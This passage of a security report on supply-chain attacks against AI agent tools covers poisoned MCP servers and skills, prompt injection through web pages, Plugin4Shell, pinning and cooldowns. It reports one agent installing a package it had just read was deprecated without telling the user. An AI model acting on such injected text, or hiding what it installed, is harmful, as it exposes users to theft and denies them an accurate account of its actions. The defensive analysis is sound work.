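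The OX study also suggests that scanners built for packages check the wrong parts of MCP servers and skills. In the npm test, 72% of malicious versions used install scripts, and one rule about such scripts accounted for a large part of what GuardDog caught. Among the MCP servers that OX flagged, only 16% ran harmful code during installation or loading, while 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning. Among flagged skills, 0% ran harmful code at those stages, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. A scanner that finds such instructions still has to determine whether the skill needs to send the data to do its task.

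Many servers run on the publisher's own infrastructure, so there is no code to scan. OX found this for 67% of servers, though it isn't clear whether that figure covers all the servers in the study or only the flagged ones. Afsar found that about half the servers in the official registry were remote-only. If OX's 67% and the 82% it found malicious from the first observed version both describe the flagged servers, at least 49% of those servers were malicious from that version and had no code to scan.

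OX's chief executive uses the findings to call for a new model of software trust, and his company would gain from one. But remote servers are hard to check, whatever the exact percentage. Reading a remote mail server's definitions and making test calls won't reveal a hidden recipient. A reviewer could still find one by connecting a test account at the mail service and checking that account's log, unless the publisher's code recognises the test account and sends its messages unaltered.

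## Why does the alarm come late once a tool is in use?

Suppose the accountant's mail tool starts copying every invoice to a stranger. Before the copying stops everywhere, someone has to notice a problem, confirm that the tool is the cause and warn the public. Then the registry has to remove the tool, and every user has to uninstall it. Different people do these things, and each sees only part of what is happening.

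| Stage | Who has to act | What they can see | What slows them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | A user, a researcher or someone who runs a scanner | Users see results and perhaps a log; outsiders see published files | The tool still does its job, and few people are looking |
| Confirm | Whoever noticed, sometimes with the publisher | The code of a package, but only the answers of a remote server | Innocent explanations, and publishers who don't reply |
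| Warn | Whoever confirmed it | Their own evidence, but not who uses the tool | Fear of a false accusation, or a wish to have the tool removed first |
| Remove | The registry | Its own listing and the reports it receives | Few staff, and rules that protect popular packages |
| Uninstall | Each user or IT department | Their own machines | They miss the warning or don't know they have the tool |

The slowest stage varies. On skills.sh it was noticing the harmful skills, since they were removed less than 12 hours after Zenity Labs reported them. With `postmark-mcp`, if Koi's software did raise an alarm when the harmful version was released, most of the eight days went into confirming the problem and warning people.

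Confirming a problem often means finding the tool's publisher first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that OX Security could identify a source owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Even a known owner may take a long time to reply. In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, OX Security describes reporting a serious flaw to LangFlow, an IBM-owned framework for AI applications, on 11 January 2026. LangFlow's maintainers first acknowledged it directly on 18 March, 66 days later. A malicious publisher has no reason to help and may delete the package, as `postmark-mcp`'s publisher did.

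### Why so little looks wrong

Users usually notice a bad tool because it stops working, so a careful attacker keeps it working. ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows* describes a campaign called TrojanPony, which the company AIR Security traces to July. The attackers copied well-known skills and plugins for coding assistants, added words such as "improved" to the names and left most functions intact. On Windows, an infected skill also starts a genuine, signed update program for the text editor Notepad++. That program loads a tampered file placed next to it, which adds exceptions to Microsoft's virus scanner and installs a password stealer under the name of a normal Windows process.

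On 26 November, AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories containing this malware. If nobody had warned about the campaign before then, detection took four to five months, far longer than in any of the four attacks with detailed timelines.

The mail tool is even harder to catch because it needs no malware on the laptop and still reports success. The hidden recipient in `postmark-mcp` required no new connection because the mail service delivered the extra copy, so a firewall that blocks unfamiliar network addresses would have let it through.

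Tools that contact many systems produce a lot of ordinary traffic, which can hide harmful connections. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an administrator's workstation at the security company Corelight. In one week, the tool servers on it made more than 1,600 connections to 11 management systems, including the firewall and the system that collects security logs. A harmful tool with the same credentials could add a dozen connections without changing the traffic much.

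A change to a remote tool server's code leaves no trace on the customer's machines. The service the tool acts on may have a useful record, such as a mail service's list of recipients, but somebody has to read it and know which recipients don't belong.

### What clients and inventories record

A security team could spot a rewritten tool definition if the clients kept each version. According to trackr.live, Claude Desktop, Cursor and the Copilot agent in the editor VS Code don't write the full tool list anywhere that a company's central log system can collect it. The definition stays in the program's memory only while the model uses it, so if someone suspects a week later that a description changed, they have no earlier version to compare it with. The company also can't intercept a local server's definitions on the network, because the server and the client exchange them inside one machine.

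This evidence is weak. It comes from trackr.live, an anonymous blog by a practitioner, which reports no systematic test of the clients, and the clients' makers may have added logs since. But the evidence is consistent with the protocol's rules, which don't require a client to keep old definitions.

Keeping records wouldn't be enough, because someone still has to tell harmful changes from ordinary ones. A maintainer who rewords three descriptions in an update sets off the same alert as an attacker would. Servers under development change all day, and trackr.live calls them the most common reason teams switch such alerts off in the second month.

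Inventories can also fall short because a tool's name and version number may not identify what is running. On the Corelight workstation, one tool server kept the same version number for five weeks while it ran with 15 different sets of supporting packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software kit. Help Net Security doesn't report that any of these updates was harmful. If one had been, an inventory would have shown the same entry throughout, and the team couldn't have used it to work out when the harmful package was on the machine.

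Many companies don't have even that entry. In ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*, Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman says that tool servers "don't appear in any asset inventory" and skip the checks that companies apply to suppliers. The word "any" is surely too strong, and Koi sells a remedy for the problem. Still, a company with no record of installing `postmark-mcp` would have had trouble acting on the warning, even if it read it the same day.

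### What one day is worth

Some harm accumulates with use. If a tool copies one email each time the agent sends one, the number of stolen emails is

*H* = *N* × *u* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of installations, *u* is the number of uses per installation per day, and *d* is the number of days the harmful version runs.

An invented example shows what each stage contributes. Say 500 firms use a mail tool on the day it turns harmful, and ten more install it every day until the registry removes it. Each firm sends 20 emails a day, and the tool copies them. Someone notices the copying after eight days, confirms the cause a day later and publishes a warning the day after that. The registry removes the tool two days after the warning. On average, firms keep using the tool for ten days after the warning, or for ten days after installing it if they install it after the warning.

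The original 500 firms then run the harmful version for 20 days on average, which gives 500 × 20 × 20 = 200,000 stolen emails. The 100 firms that join before the warning run it for about 15 days and lose 30,000. The 20 that join between the warning and the removal lose another 4,000. The total is 234,000, of which 124,000 (53%) are stolen after the public warning.

| One day saved in | Emails protected | Victims spared if the tool steals keys at installation |
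|---|---|---|
| Noticing, confirming or warning | 13,900 | 10 |
| Removal from the registry | 2,000 | 10 |
| The average time to uninstall | 12,400 | 0 |

Saving a day at any point before the warning helps equally, because everything afterwards happens a day sooner. Removing the tool a day sooner helps much less, because it only keeps out new users. Getting existing users to uninstall a day sooner helps almost as much as an earlier warning. Even if someone noticed the copying after one day instead of eight, the total would fall by only about 40%, because the firms would still take ten days to react.

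The last column covers a tool that steals passwords and keys as soon as it is installed or updated. If all 500 firms update on the first day, they lose their keys by that evening, and no later stage can undo this. Another 120 firms lose theirs before the registry removes the tool. By this count, removing the tool now helps as much as noticing it, and uninstalling it doesn't help at all. Uninstalling may still stop the tool from stealing new keys, and a firm that replaces its old keys quickly can limit what the thief does with them.

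Even a few minutes' delay in detection matters when a package is popular. By PyPI's count, the harmful LiteLLM versions averaged nearly 800 downloads a minute, including automated downloads, before the quarantine.

How soon people can detect an attack depends on what reveals it. Those who recognise it by its effects, such as a frozen laptop or a strange recipient in a mail log, can do so only after it has affected a machine or account. A tool that steals keys at installation has already done its full damage to the first victim by then. But if a tool copies emails, an alarm after the first ten could still prevent nearly all of the harm.

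A researcher who examines a tool's release can find a problem without waiting for someone to be harmed, and a registry could run the same check before anyone can install the tool. But this works only when the release contains the harmful part. When the code changes on a remote server, outsiders can look only for its effects.

### Deprecated servers that agents keep installing

Some tools stay in use even though a warning exists. In November 2026, the research group Glow Labs gave the name MCPhantom to a pattern it had found in transcripts of AI coding sessions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* explains that a developer asks an agent to set up a tool server, such as one for GitHub, and the agent has to choose a package. In the documented example, the agent installed an old GitHub server by Anthropic instead of the one GitHub maintains.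 The old server's code repository has a notice saying that it will get no more security updates.

Anthropic had published the old servers as reference examples. Model Context Protocol describes the reference servers it still maintains as educational examples and "not as production-ready solutions". Agents apparently choose the old servers because their names are common in the models' training data. Glow Labs reviewed only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server. In 98% of them, the agent seemed to have supplied the name from its training data, and in the rest the user had asked for the old package. The review doesn't show how often agents make this mistake, but the pattern appeared across several clients and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

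Glow Labs also found four serious vulnerabilities in these servers. The worst is in the Puppeteer server, which lets an agent control a web browser. Hostile text on a web page can lead the agent to start any program on the machine instead of the browser. The client treats this call as covered by the user's approval of web browsing. When Glow Labs reported the flaw, the maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it.

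npm has counted more than 17.3 million downloads of the deprecated packages since July 2025, after the archiving. Downloads include repeats and automated builds, so the number of people at risk is much smaller. Nobody had seen an attacker exploit the flaws either, and the harm so far may be zero. But if an attack does begin, the vulnerable copies will already be in place.

Companies could not rely on endpoint monitoring, dependency scanners or software inventories to alert them to these servers. Endpoint monitoring, which watches what programs do on each computer, records a trusted program installing a public package, which happens all the time. Dependency scanners read the file in which a project lists its packages, but an agent that starts a server through npx adds nothing to that file. The four flaws also have no entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so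 scanners can't match them against it. Software inventories omit these servers because the servers are not installed applications.

Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, names four parties who could fix this. Client makers could block deprecated servers or warn about them, including those already installed, but that would protect only the users of those clients. Model makers could teach their models the new names, which Cohen thinks is too expensive to be likely. Package owners could repair the flaws, and only this would protect people who keep using the old servers. Security companies could check an agent's commands before they run, which many clients already allow outside programs to do. Cohen, who works for a security company himself, points out that this last option works today, and he seems right that it needs the least cooperation. Because there are four parties who could act, each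 can reasonably expect one of the others to do it.

npm's rules prevent the owners from removing the packages. An owner may withdraw a package only if it has no other owners, no other public package depends on it, and it has fewer than 300 weekly downloads. The old GitHub server has six owners and had 185,239 downloads in one week. The rule presumably exists because suddenly losing a popular package breaks other people's programs, but it also makes a vulnerable package harder to withdraw as more people use it.

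The maintainers said they would consider marking the package as deprecated on npm. Deprecation triggers a warning but doesn't block installation. In one session, an agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, and installed it without telling the user.

### OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about whether the way MCP starts local tool servers is a flaw. A client starts a server by passing a command from a settings file to the operating system. The official MCP software kits do not check that the command starts a tool server. If the command does something else, such as deleting files, the client gets an error message only after it has run.

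This becomes dangerous when an application lets an outsider supply the command. OX Security says it ran its own commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained ten CVE entries for flaws in separate products. It calls the kits' behaviour a design flaw that developers unknowingly inherit.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, Anthropic considered the behaviour expected and replied that it was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with local servers and make developers responsible for securing their own code. The security policy published by Model Context Protocol also excludes attacks between a client and a local server the client has started from what the kits defend against.

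Anthropic has a good argument, and a competitor of OX in the security business makes it best. *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”* (Hirschberg, 2026) lists many ordinary programs that run commands from a settings file. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has started programs from almost identical files since about 2015, and nobody calls that a critical flaw. When a setting is meant to hold a command, the program will run whatever command is there. In Hirschberg's view, the bugs were real but were in the applications that let strangers write to the setting.

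OX replied that "developers are not security engineers," as its researchers told ITPro, and that tens of thousands of them can't realistically be expected to discover the same danger independently. A change to the official kits would reach them all. OX proposed that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or set a flag with "unsafe" in its name before a program may run arbitrary ones. The case of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, supports OX's argument. Its developers knew about the risk and allowed only certain programs, but OX got past this in one step because the list included npx, which can be told to run anything. A useful list would therefore have to specify the whole command, not just the program's name.

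Two points weaken OX's presentation. Its figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable instances is its own estimate, and a program that uses the kit is exploitable only if an attacker can influence the command. OX also says its attack on the code editor Windsurf needs no user interaction, but the attack starts with the user copying a prompt from the attacker's website. Windsurf's agent then adds a new server to the settings file, and the server's command runs without approval. Anthropic's condition of explicit permission is clearly not met in this case, though it is fair to blame Windsurf for leaving out the approval.

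Hirschberg concedes the most important part of OX's case. Programs that run commands from settings files rely on a person to review the file first, but AI agents now edit such files themselves, sometimes because of hostile text they have read. He suggests copying direnv, a programmers' utility that asks for approval again whenever its settings file changes. This seems better than either side's position because it would keep the feature Anthropic defends, and users wouldn't depend on every developer getting the checks right. But it would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, because a start command can stay the same while the package behind it changes.

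The dispute also slowed warnings. Because there was no central fix, OX had to notify the affected projects separately, in more than 30 disclosures, and its published table lists only three of the ten CVE entries as patched. Responsibility has also become more spread out, since Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation in 2025 (TechTarget, *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI*).

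A similar argument came up again in October. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft declined reports from the company Forever Security about files that a malicious project could read. Both pointed to the prompt that asks developers whether they trust a project's folder. Forever's researcher Gal Weizman answered that the assistant is unusable without that trust, so everyone clicks "Trust". If he is right, the prompt shifts responsibility to users without giving them a real choice.

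### What registries and the law require

Registries promise little review, and some do less than their users probably assume. The official MCP Registry tells users to expect almost no moderation. When OX submitted a harmless imitation of a malicious server to 11 registries, nine accepted it. Displaying security check results may not help much either. When AIR Security investigated, one of the TrojanPony skills was still listed in a public directory with a "pass" from three automated security services. npm removes packages that contain malware, but Cohen found no case where it removed one for being vulnerable.

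European law now sets reporting deadlines for some publishers. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which include software, to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report later. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, the duty covers products already on the market, and national authorities enforce it.

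A takeover like LiteLLM's is the kind of event the law is meant to cover. Mondaq's legal briefing *Ready, respond, report* gives the example of an attacker who compromises a manufacturer's release channel for security updates. But a serious flaw that nobody is known to have exploited doesn't trigger the duty, so the MCPhantom vulnerabilities wouldn't qualify even if the old servers were commercial products.

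Many third-party tools fall outside the EU Cyber Resilience Act. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*, the Act doesn't cover open-source software from which the publisher makes no money, but it does cover a free product if the manufacturer earns money from other services through it. The Act would therefore probably cover Postmark's own tool server, which leads people to a paid mail service, but not the free copy on npm. Even if the Act did cover the copy, its author was the attacker and would be unlikely to report himself.

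It is less clear whether the Act covers remote tool servers. Software reached only through a browser is not a product under the Act, but a remote service counts as part of a product if the product needs it to work and the same manufacturer is responsible for both. On that reading, the Act could cover a client maker's own remote server but might not cover a stand-alone server from another party.

The September duties apply only to manufacturers, so a directory that only lists other people's tools doesn't have to report under them. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the duties will extend on 11 December 2027 to organisations that support open-source projects, which the law calls stewards. Their duty will cover only products they help to develop, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively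 Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026).

Even when the law covers a publisher, it addresses only part of the delay. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer is reasonably certain that an event has occurred, so the rule wouldn't shorten the eight days before anyone noticed in the invented mail example. Manufacturers must also inform affected users once they are aware of an event, as Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* sets out. This could shorten the period in which firms keep using a tool because they haven't heard the warning. But a manufacturer can inform only the users it can reach, and a publisher on npm usually knows how many times its package was downloaded but not who downloaded it.

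Users and outside researchers gave the first public warnings in the known attacks, but they cannot yet use the EU's reporting platform. ENISA plans to accept voluntary reports in a later phase.

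## How much do fixed versions and waiting periods help?

Two easy controls limit the damage from a release that nobody yet knows is harmful. *Pinning* means accepting only one exact version of a tool, so that any change requires a new decision. A *waiting period*, also called a cooldown, means not installing a release until it has been public for a set time. Neither control requires the user to recognise malicious code.

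### How pinning works

When a user approves a tool, the client records its exact version and preferably a hash of its content. A hash is a short string calculated from the files, and changing even one character in them changes the hash. Each time the client loads the tool, it hashes the content it is about to use and compares the result with the recorded hash. If the two differ, the client either refuses to run the tool or shows the user what changed and asks for approval again.

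A version number alone is a weaker pin because it doesn't fix the versions of the other packages the tool loads. On the Corelight workstation, those packages kept changing while the tool's version number stayed the same. A lock file mostly solves this problem.

Users can pin a package, a tool definition or an endpoint (the web address of a remote server), and each pin catches different changes:

| What the user pins | What the client compares | What it catches | What it misses |
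|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Hashes of the tool's files and its supporting packages | New code, and new definitions that come with it | Anything the program downloads while it runs |
| Tool definition | A hash of every tool's name, description and input format | Reworded descriptions, new inputs and added tools | New code behind the same definition |
| Endpoint | The server's address | A registry entry that now points to another host | New code at the same address, or a new owner of the domain |

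Customers of a remote server have no copy of its code, so they can pin only its tool definitions and address. This rules out pinning the code, the strongest kind of pin, for about half of the servers in the official registry.

A pin also preserves whatever the user first accepted, including flaws that later versions fix and malware that was there from the start.

### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a definition has changed, but not who changed it. With a digital signature, the publisher signs each definition with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key. In 2025, Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed a scheme like this for MCP, called the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI). Publishers would also number the versions of their tool definitions and couldn't alter a version after publishing it. The client would ask for approval again when a tool's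 definition or permissions changed.

Signatures would help most when a stranger takes over an address. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can answer requests there but doesn't have the old publisher's key, so the client would reject any new definitions. Signatures would do less against someone who steals the key along with the account. They would do nothing against a publisher who turns hostile, since the developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the harmful version himself.

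MCP still doesn't require tool definitions to be signed, or to be approved again when they change. The official registry numbers the versions of its entries, but the entries don't contain tool definitions, so a client can't use the version history to check whether a definition has changed.

### Two approvals that did not hold

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor tied its approval of a tool server only to the server's name in a project's settings file. Someone who could edit a shared project could therefore add a server with a harmless start command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command with a harmful one. Cursor ran the new command without asking, and ran it again whenever the colleague opened the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected.

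The researchers, from the security company Check Point, reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Check Point's tests confirmed the fix. Any change to the settings entry, even an added space, now requires new approval. This is close to what Hirschberg later recommended for all such settings files, but it doesn't cover changes to the package that the command runs.

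A flaw called Plugin4Shell let coding agents load the wrong code even when a plugin was pinned to an exact version. Marketplaces for these agents can pin a plugin to a *commit*, a saved state of the code identified by a 40-character hash. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, four widely used agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git, the program that manages the code, can select something else in the repository with a misleading name instead of the commit, and the agents then loaded it.

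To use the flaw, an attacker had to control the plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. Reviewing the plugin didn't help, because the reviewers examined the pinned commit and the agent loaded something else. Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace moved its pin to a newer commit, the attacker's code could reach existing users without any action on their part.

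Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the repair as a single line of code that checks what the agent actually loaded and stops if it doesn't match the pin. The four vendors responded differently:

| Agent | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 | Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June 2026 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on 12 August |
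| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Still none found on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it for most users | Google confirmed this on 4 August |

These dates come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which also notes that GitHub's documentation describes pinned plugins as immune to later changes of this kind. According to ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform forbids the misleading names. That protects Copilot users whose plugins are hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) identifies Bitbucket as one host that allows such names.

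AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and some of its claims go too far. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, although the Cursor flaw was public a year earlier. It also says the flaw affected millions of agents, but that seems to count everyone who uses the four products, and a victim would also need to have a plugin whose repository an attacker controls. However, AIR did build working attacks against all four agents, and OpenAI's changelog confirms that Codex now verifies the commit.

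Some plugins have no pin. Red Hat (2026) wrote in August that Claude Code plugin updates use no version pinning or content hash, so a user who reinstalls a plugin gets the newest code in its repository. This seems to contradict AIR, probably because the two describe different arrangements. A marketplace can pin a plugin but doesn't have to.

### How waiting periods work

With a waiting period of seven days, the package installer checks each version's release date in the registry and ignores any version less than seven days old. A user who requests the newest version gets the newest one that is at least a week old. If someone discovers that a release is harmful and the registry removes it within those seven days, the user never installs it.

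The programmer Nesbitt found in a survey that five JavaScript package managers added a waiting period within six months, starting with pnpm in September 2025 and including npm in February 2026. The Python installers uv and pip have one too. This matters for tool servers because many local ones start through npx, part of npm, or uvx, part of uv.

Waiting periods vary widely in length. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, while Snyk delays automatic upgrades by 21 days. Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to a project's packages, introduced an optional waiting period in July 2025 and now waits three days by default.

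A waiting period in a service like Dependabot doesn't apply to packages that people or agents install directly. In the case GitGuardian investigated, an agent updated a project's lock file itself and brought in the harmful LiteLLM version, so a waiting period in Dependabot would have made no difference. One in the agent's package manager would probably have kept that version out.

Waiting periods are harder to apply to skills and plugins that come straight from code repositories, because it is less clear when a version was published. Nesbitt gives the example of GitHub Actions (reusable steps for automated builds), where Dependabot counts the wait from the commit date. A version committed 100 days ago but released yesterday therefore passes a seven-day wait. A directory of skills would need to keep its own record of when each version first appeared.

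Remote servers have no releases for a client to delay. A client could wait a week before accepting a changed tool definition, but its calls would run the publisher's new code immediately, so the old definition might no longer match what the tool does.

### The evidence for waiting

In November 2025, the engineer William Woodruff reviewed ten supply chain attacks, in which attackers reach their victims through software the victims depend on. According to Nesbitt, eight of the ten had a window of opportunity shorter than a week. A seven-day wait would therefore have blocked most of them.

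Ten attacks are too few for a precise estimate. Even if Woodruff had drawn them at random, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%. They were also known attacks, which are not a fair sample of all attacks. Woodruff's claim is narrower than some summaries suggest. *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that waiting stops most of the highly visible attacks with mass impact, but not every attacker.

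On 31 March 2026, attackers used a compromised npm account to publish versions of the popular package axios that also installed a program for controlling the victim's machine. The attack was reportedly flagged in about three hours. If so, even a one-day wait before installing new versions would probably have been enough to avoid it.

Waiting may work less well for agent tools than for popular software libraries. Of the four attacks with detailed timelines, only the LiteLLM attack involved a popular library, and a public warning came after 70 minutes. The attacks on `postmark-mcp` and skills.sh went unreported for more than seven days. Four cases can't establish a pattern, but many security companies scan popular packages, and far fewer people watch a new mail server or a directory of skills.

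Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) provide the best data on who uses waiting periods, in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*. Among the 10,000 most popular repositories on GitHub, they found 1,462 active ones with a usable Dependabot configuration. Only 135 of these, about 9%, adopted a waiting period between July 2025 and April 2026.

Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 adoptions for which the team could find a reason. In 43 of the 75 cases where it was the only motive, a warning from a program that checks settings had triggered the change. Nearly all adopters set one general delay, and 64% of those delays were seven days. Nesbitt notes that one such program, zizmor, flags delays shorter than seven days by default, which may explain why seven days is so common.

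One repository's settings file mistakenly used the name `default` instead of `default-days`, so the waiting period it listed delayed nothing. A security control that does nothing is hard to notice when no attack is under way, as with the pins in Plugin4Shell.

Tanaka and colleagues measured how many projects had adopted waiting periods, but not whether waiting prevents attacks. Their figures also predate Dependabot's three-day default. Only about one in eleven projects had chosen to wait, so the default has probably made more projects wait than voluntary adoption did.

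### Security fixes arrive late too

A waiting period also delays releases that fix a vulnerability, which attackers may exploit in the meantime. The usual solution is to exempt security fixes. Dependabot does this automatically. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir programming language, ends the wait when the installed version has a known security problem. Willison advises users to watch security advisories and their packages' release notes for urgent fixes.

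These answers work only if someone labels the update as a security fix. Cursor's release notes for version 1.3 didn't mention the approval flaw. According to Digital Matters, the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 didn't mention Plugin4Shell either, and the flaw had no CVE identifier. Even users who read the notes would have had no reason to update quickly, and nothing would have triggered an automatic exemption.

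For most users, waiting a few days still seems worthwhile, since it does little harm when a release contains no urgent fix. The exception is software that strangers can reach over the internet. Its owners should be able to skip the wait quickly, because an attacker can exploit a newly announced flaw directly. As Datadog Security Labs point out, a waiting period of any length will also let through accidental flaws that nobody has found yet.

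### If everyone waits, who finds the attacks?

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because other people install the release at once, are harmed by the attack, and warn everyone else through their complaints. Paterson considers this free-riding immoral and thinks waiting would stop working if everybody did it.

Whether Paterson is right depends on who finds the attacks. If scanners and researchers examine releases as soon as they appear, they can find attacks while everyone else waits, without anyone being harmed first. Researchers and their software found three of the four known attacks.

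In the LiteLLM case, however, if the user whose laptop froze had waited a week, somebody else would have had to find the malware. Scanners might have found it within hours, as they did with the skills.sh attacker's first package on PyPI, but Datadog Security Labs notes that scanners such as GuardDog can detect malware only when they have rules for the signs it leaves. Having everyone wait would therefore probably delay the discovery of some new kinds of attack, though it wouldn't remove the main source of early warnings.

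Maintainers can also raise the alarm. In the discussion of *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead*, one commenter argues that waiting mainly gives maintainers time to notice that someone has stolen their login and published a release. This can work before anyone is harmed, but only if the maintainer is honest and still paying attention.

Another idea in that discussion would avoid the free-rider problem. A registry could show each new release only to security scanners and publish it after they had cleared it. All users would then wait equally, and nobody would be a test case. The Linux distribution Debian already does something similar. According to Nesbitt, its new packages spend two to ten days in an unstable version before they move to the testing version. For tool servers, holding back releases would be fairer than asking every user to set a waiting period,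 and it would protect people who don't know the setting exists.

### Patient attackers and unexamined releases

An attacker can also try to outlast the waiting period. The attacker who put a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, in 2024 had first spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust. In a forum thread titled *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a commenter who defends waiting concedes that a malicious maintainer has no fixed deadline.

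However, an attacker can't defeat a waiting period by publishing good versions first, because the wait starts with the harmful release. Even after two years of good versions, a seven-day rule would hold back the first bad one for seven days. To outlast the wait, the attacker has to keep the harm hidden after publishing it, for instance with code that does nothing for a month. Scanners can still find such code by reading it, although a short test run would miss it. The same commenter, who admits to having no firm numbers, suspects that crude attacks vastly outnumber these patient ones but that the patient ones do more damage.

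Sonatype, which sells an alternative, objects that waiting doesn't create trust. This is true, because if nobody examines a release, users know no more about it on the eighth day than on the first, and an obscure tool may go unexamined for much longer. insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, goes further, accepting that waiting periods are easy but not that they are free or effective. That seems too harsh for popular packages, given the attacks on LiteLLM and axios. Before relying on a waiting period for a little-known tool server, a user would need some evidence that people are checking its new releases.

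### Would these controls have stopped the known attacks?

The dates of the four attacks allow a rough test. The last column is partly hypothetical because it assumes that the skill marketplaces would also have enforced a waiting period.

| Attack | Pinning an exact version | Pinning the tool definition | Waiting seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| `postmark-mcp` | Works for users who pinned one of the first fifteen versions | Probably misses it | Ends about a day before the warning |
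| ClawHub | Doesn't help, because most of the skills were harmful from the start | Doesn't help, for the same reason | Outlasts the warning, but some skills were still available afterwards |
| LiteLLM | Works if the pin covers supporting packages | Misses it | Works |
| skills.sh | Works for users who pinned a copy from before 11 July | Misses it if the hash covers only the name and description | Ends about two weeks too early |

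Checking a hash of the definition would probably not have caught the harmful version of `postmark-mcp`, because Koi found only a change to the code. A user who had pinned version 1.0.15, the last harmless one, would have been safe.

But few users may have had a harmless version to pin. The package was on npm for about ten days, and its newest version was harmless for only about the first two. If new users arrived at a steady rate, about four in five installed the harmful version first, and pinning would have kept them on it.

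A seven-day wait would have run from 17 to 24 September, ending one day before Koi's warning. The firm would still have installed the harmful version, but the tool would have had one day to steal emails before the warning instead of eight. A firm that sent 20 emails a day would have had about 20 stolen by then instead of 160. In general, if *D* is the detection delay and *W* the waiting period, a tool that steals a little each day has *D* − *W* days to do so before the warning, or none if *W* is longer. If this tool had instead stolen passwords at installation, the wait would not have prevented the theft, because the firm would still have installed it before the warning.

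A fourteen-day wait would have ended six days after the warning about `postmark-mcp`, but even 21 days would have been slightly too short for skills.sh. For little-known tools, the safest choice is to keep the exact version in use and accept a newer one only after a longer wait and a review of the changes. For `postmark-mcp`, that review would have shown a single new line containing a stranger's email address.

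## How do organisations limit the damage before they know of it?

One of a firm's tools may already be harmful without anyone knowing. *Containment* means limiting in advance what each tool can access, where it can send data and what it can do without a person's approval, so that any damage stays small until someone discovers it.

Two official guides from May 2026 recommend most of the measures below. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) was written by six government agencies from five countries, including CISA, the US cyber defence agency, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), covers only MCP. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is less useful here because, as Errico and colleagues point out, it doesn't specifically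 address agents' tool calls.

Neither guide reports a test of how much any measure reduces successful attacks or how much useful work it prevents. The six agencies admit that methods for testing agent security are still immature, and that the gaps make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The argument for each measure is therefore based mainly on reasoning about how it works.

The agencies' simplest advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data. An agent that emails invoices hardly meets those conditions, so a firm that wants one has to rely on the other measures.

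### A list of permitted tools

A permitted-tool list works only if a program stops the client from starting tools that aren't on it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its co-authors recommend listing versions as well as tools and rechecking them regularly. They also want organisations to define who owns the risk of an agent system, and it makes sense to give each tool an owner too. The owner of the accountant's mail tool would know why the firm has it, receive any warning about it and have the authority to switch it off.

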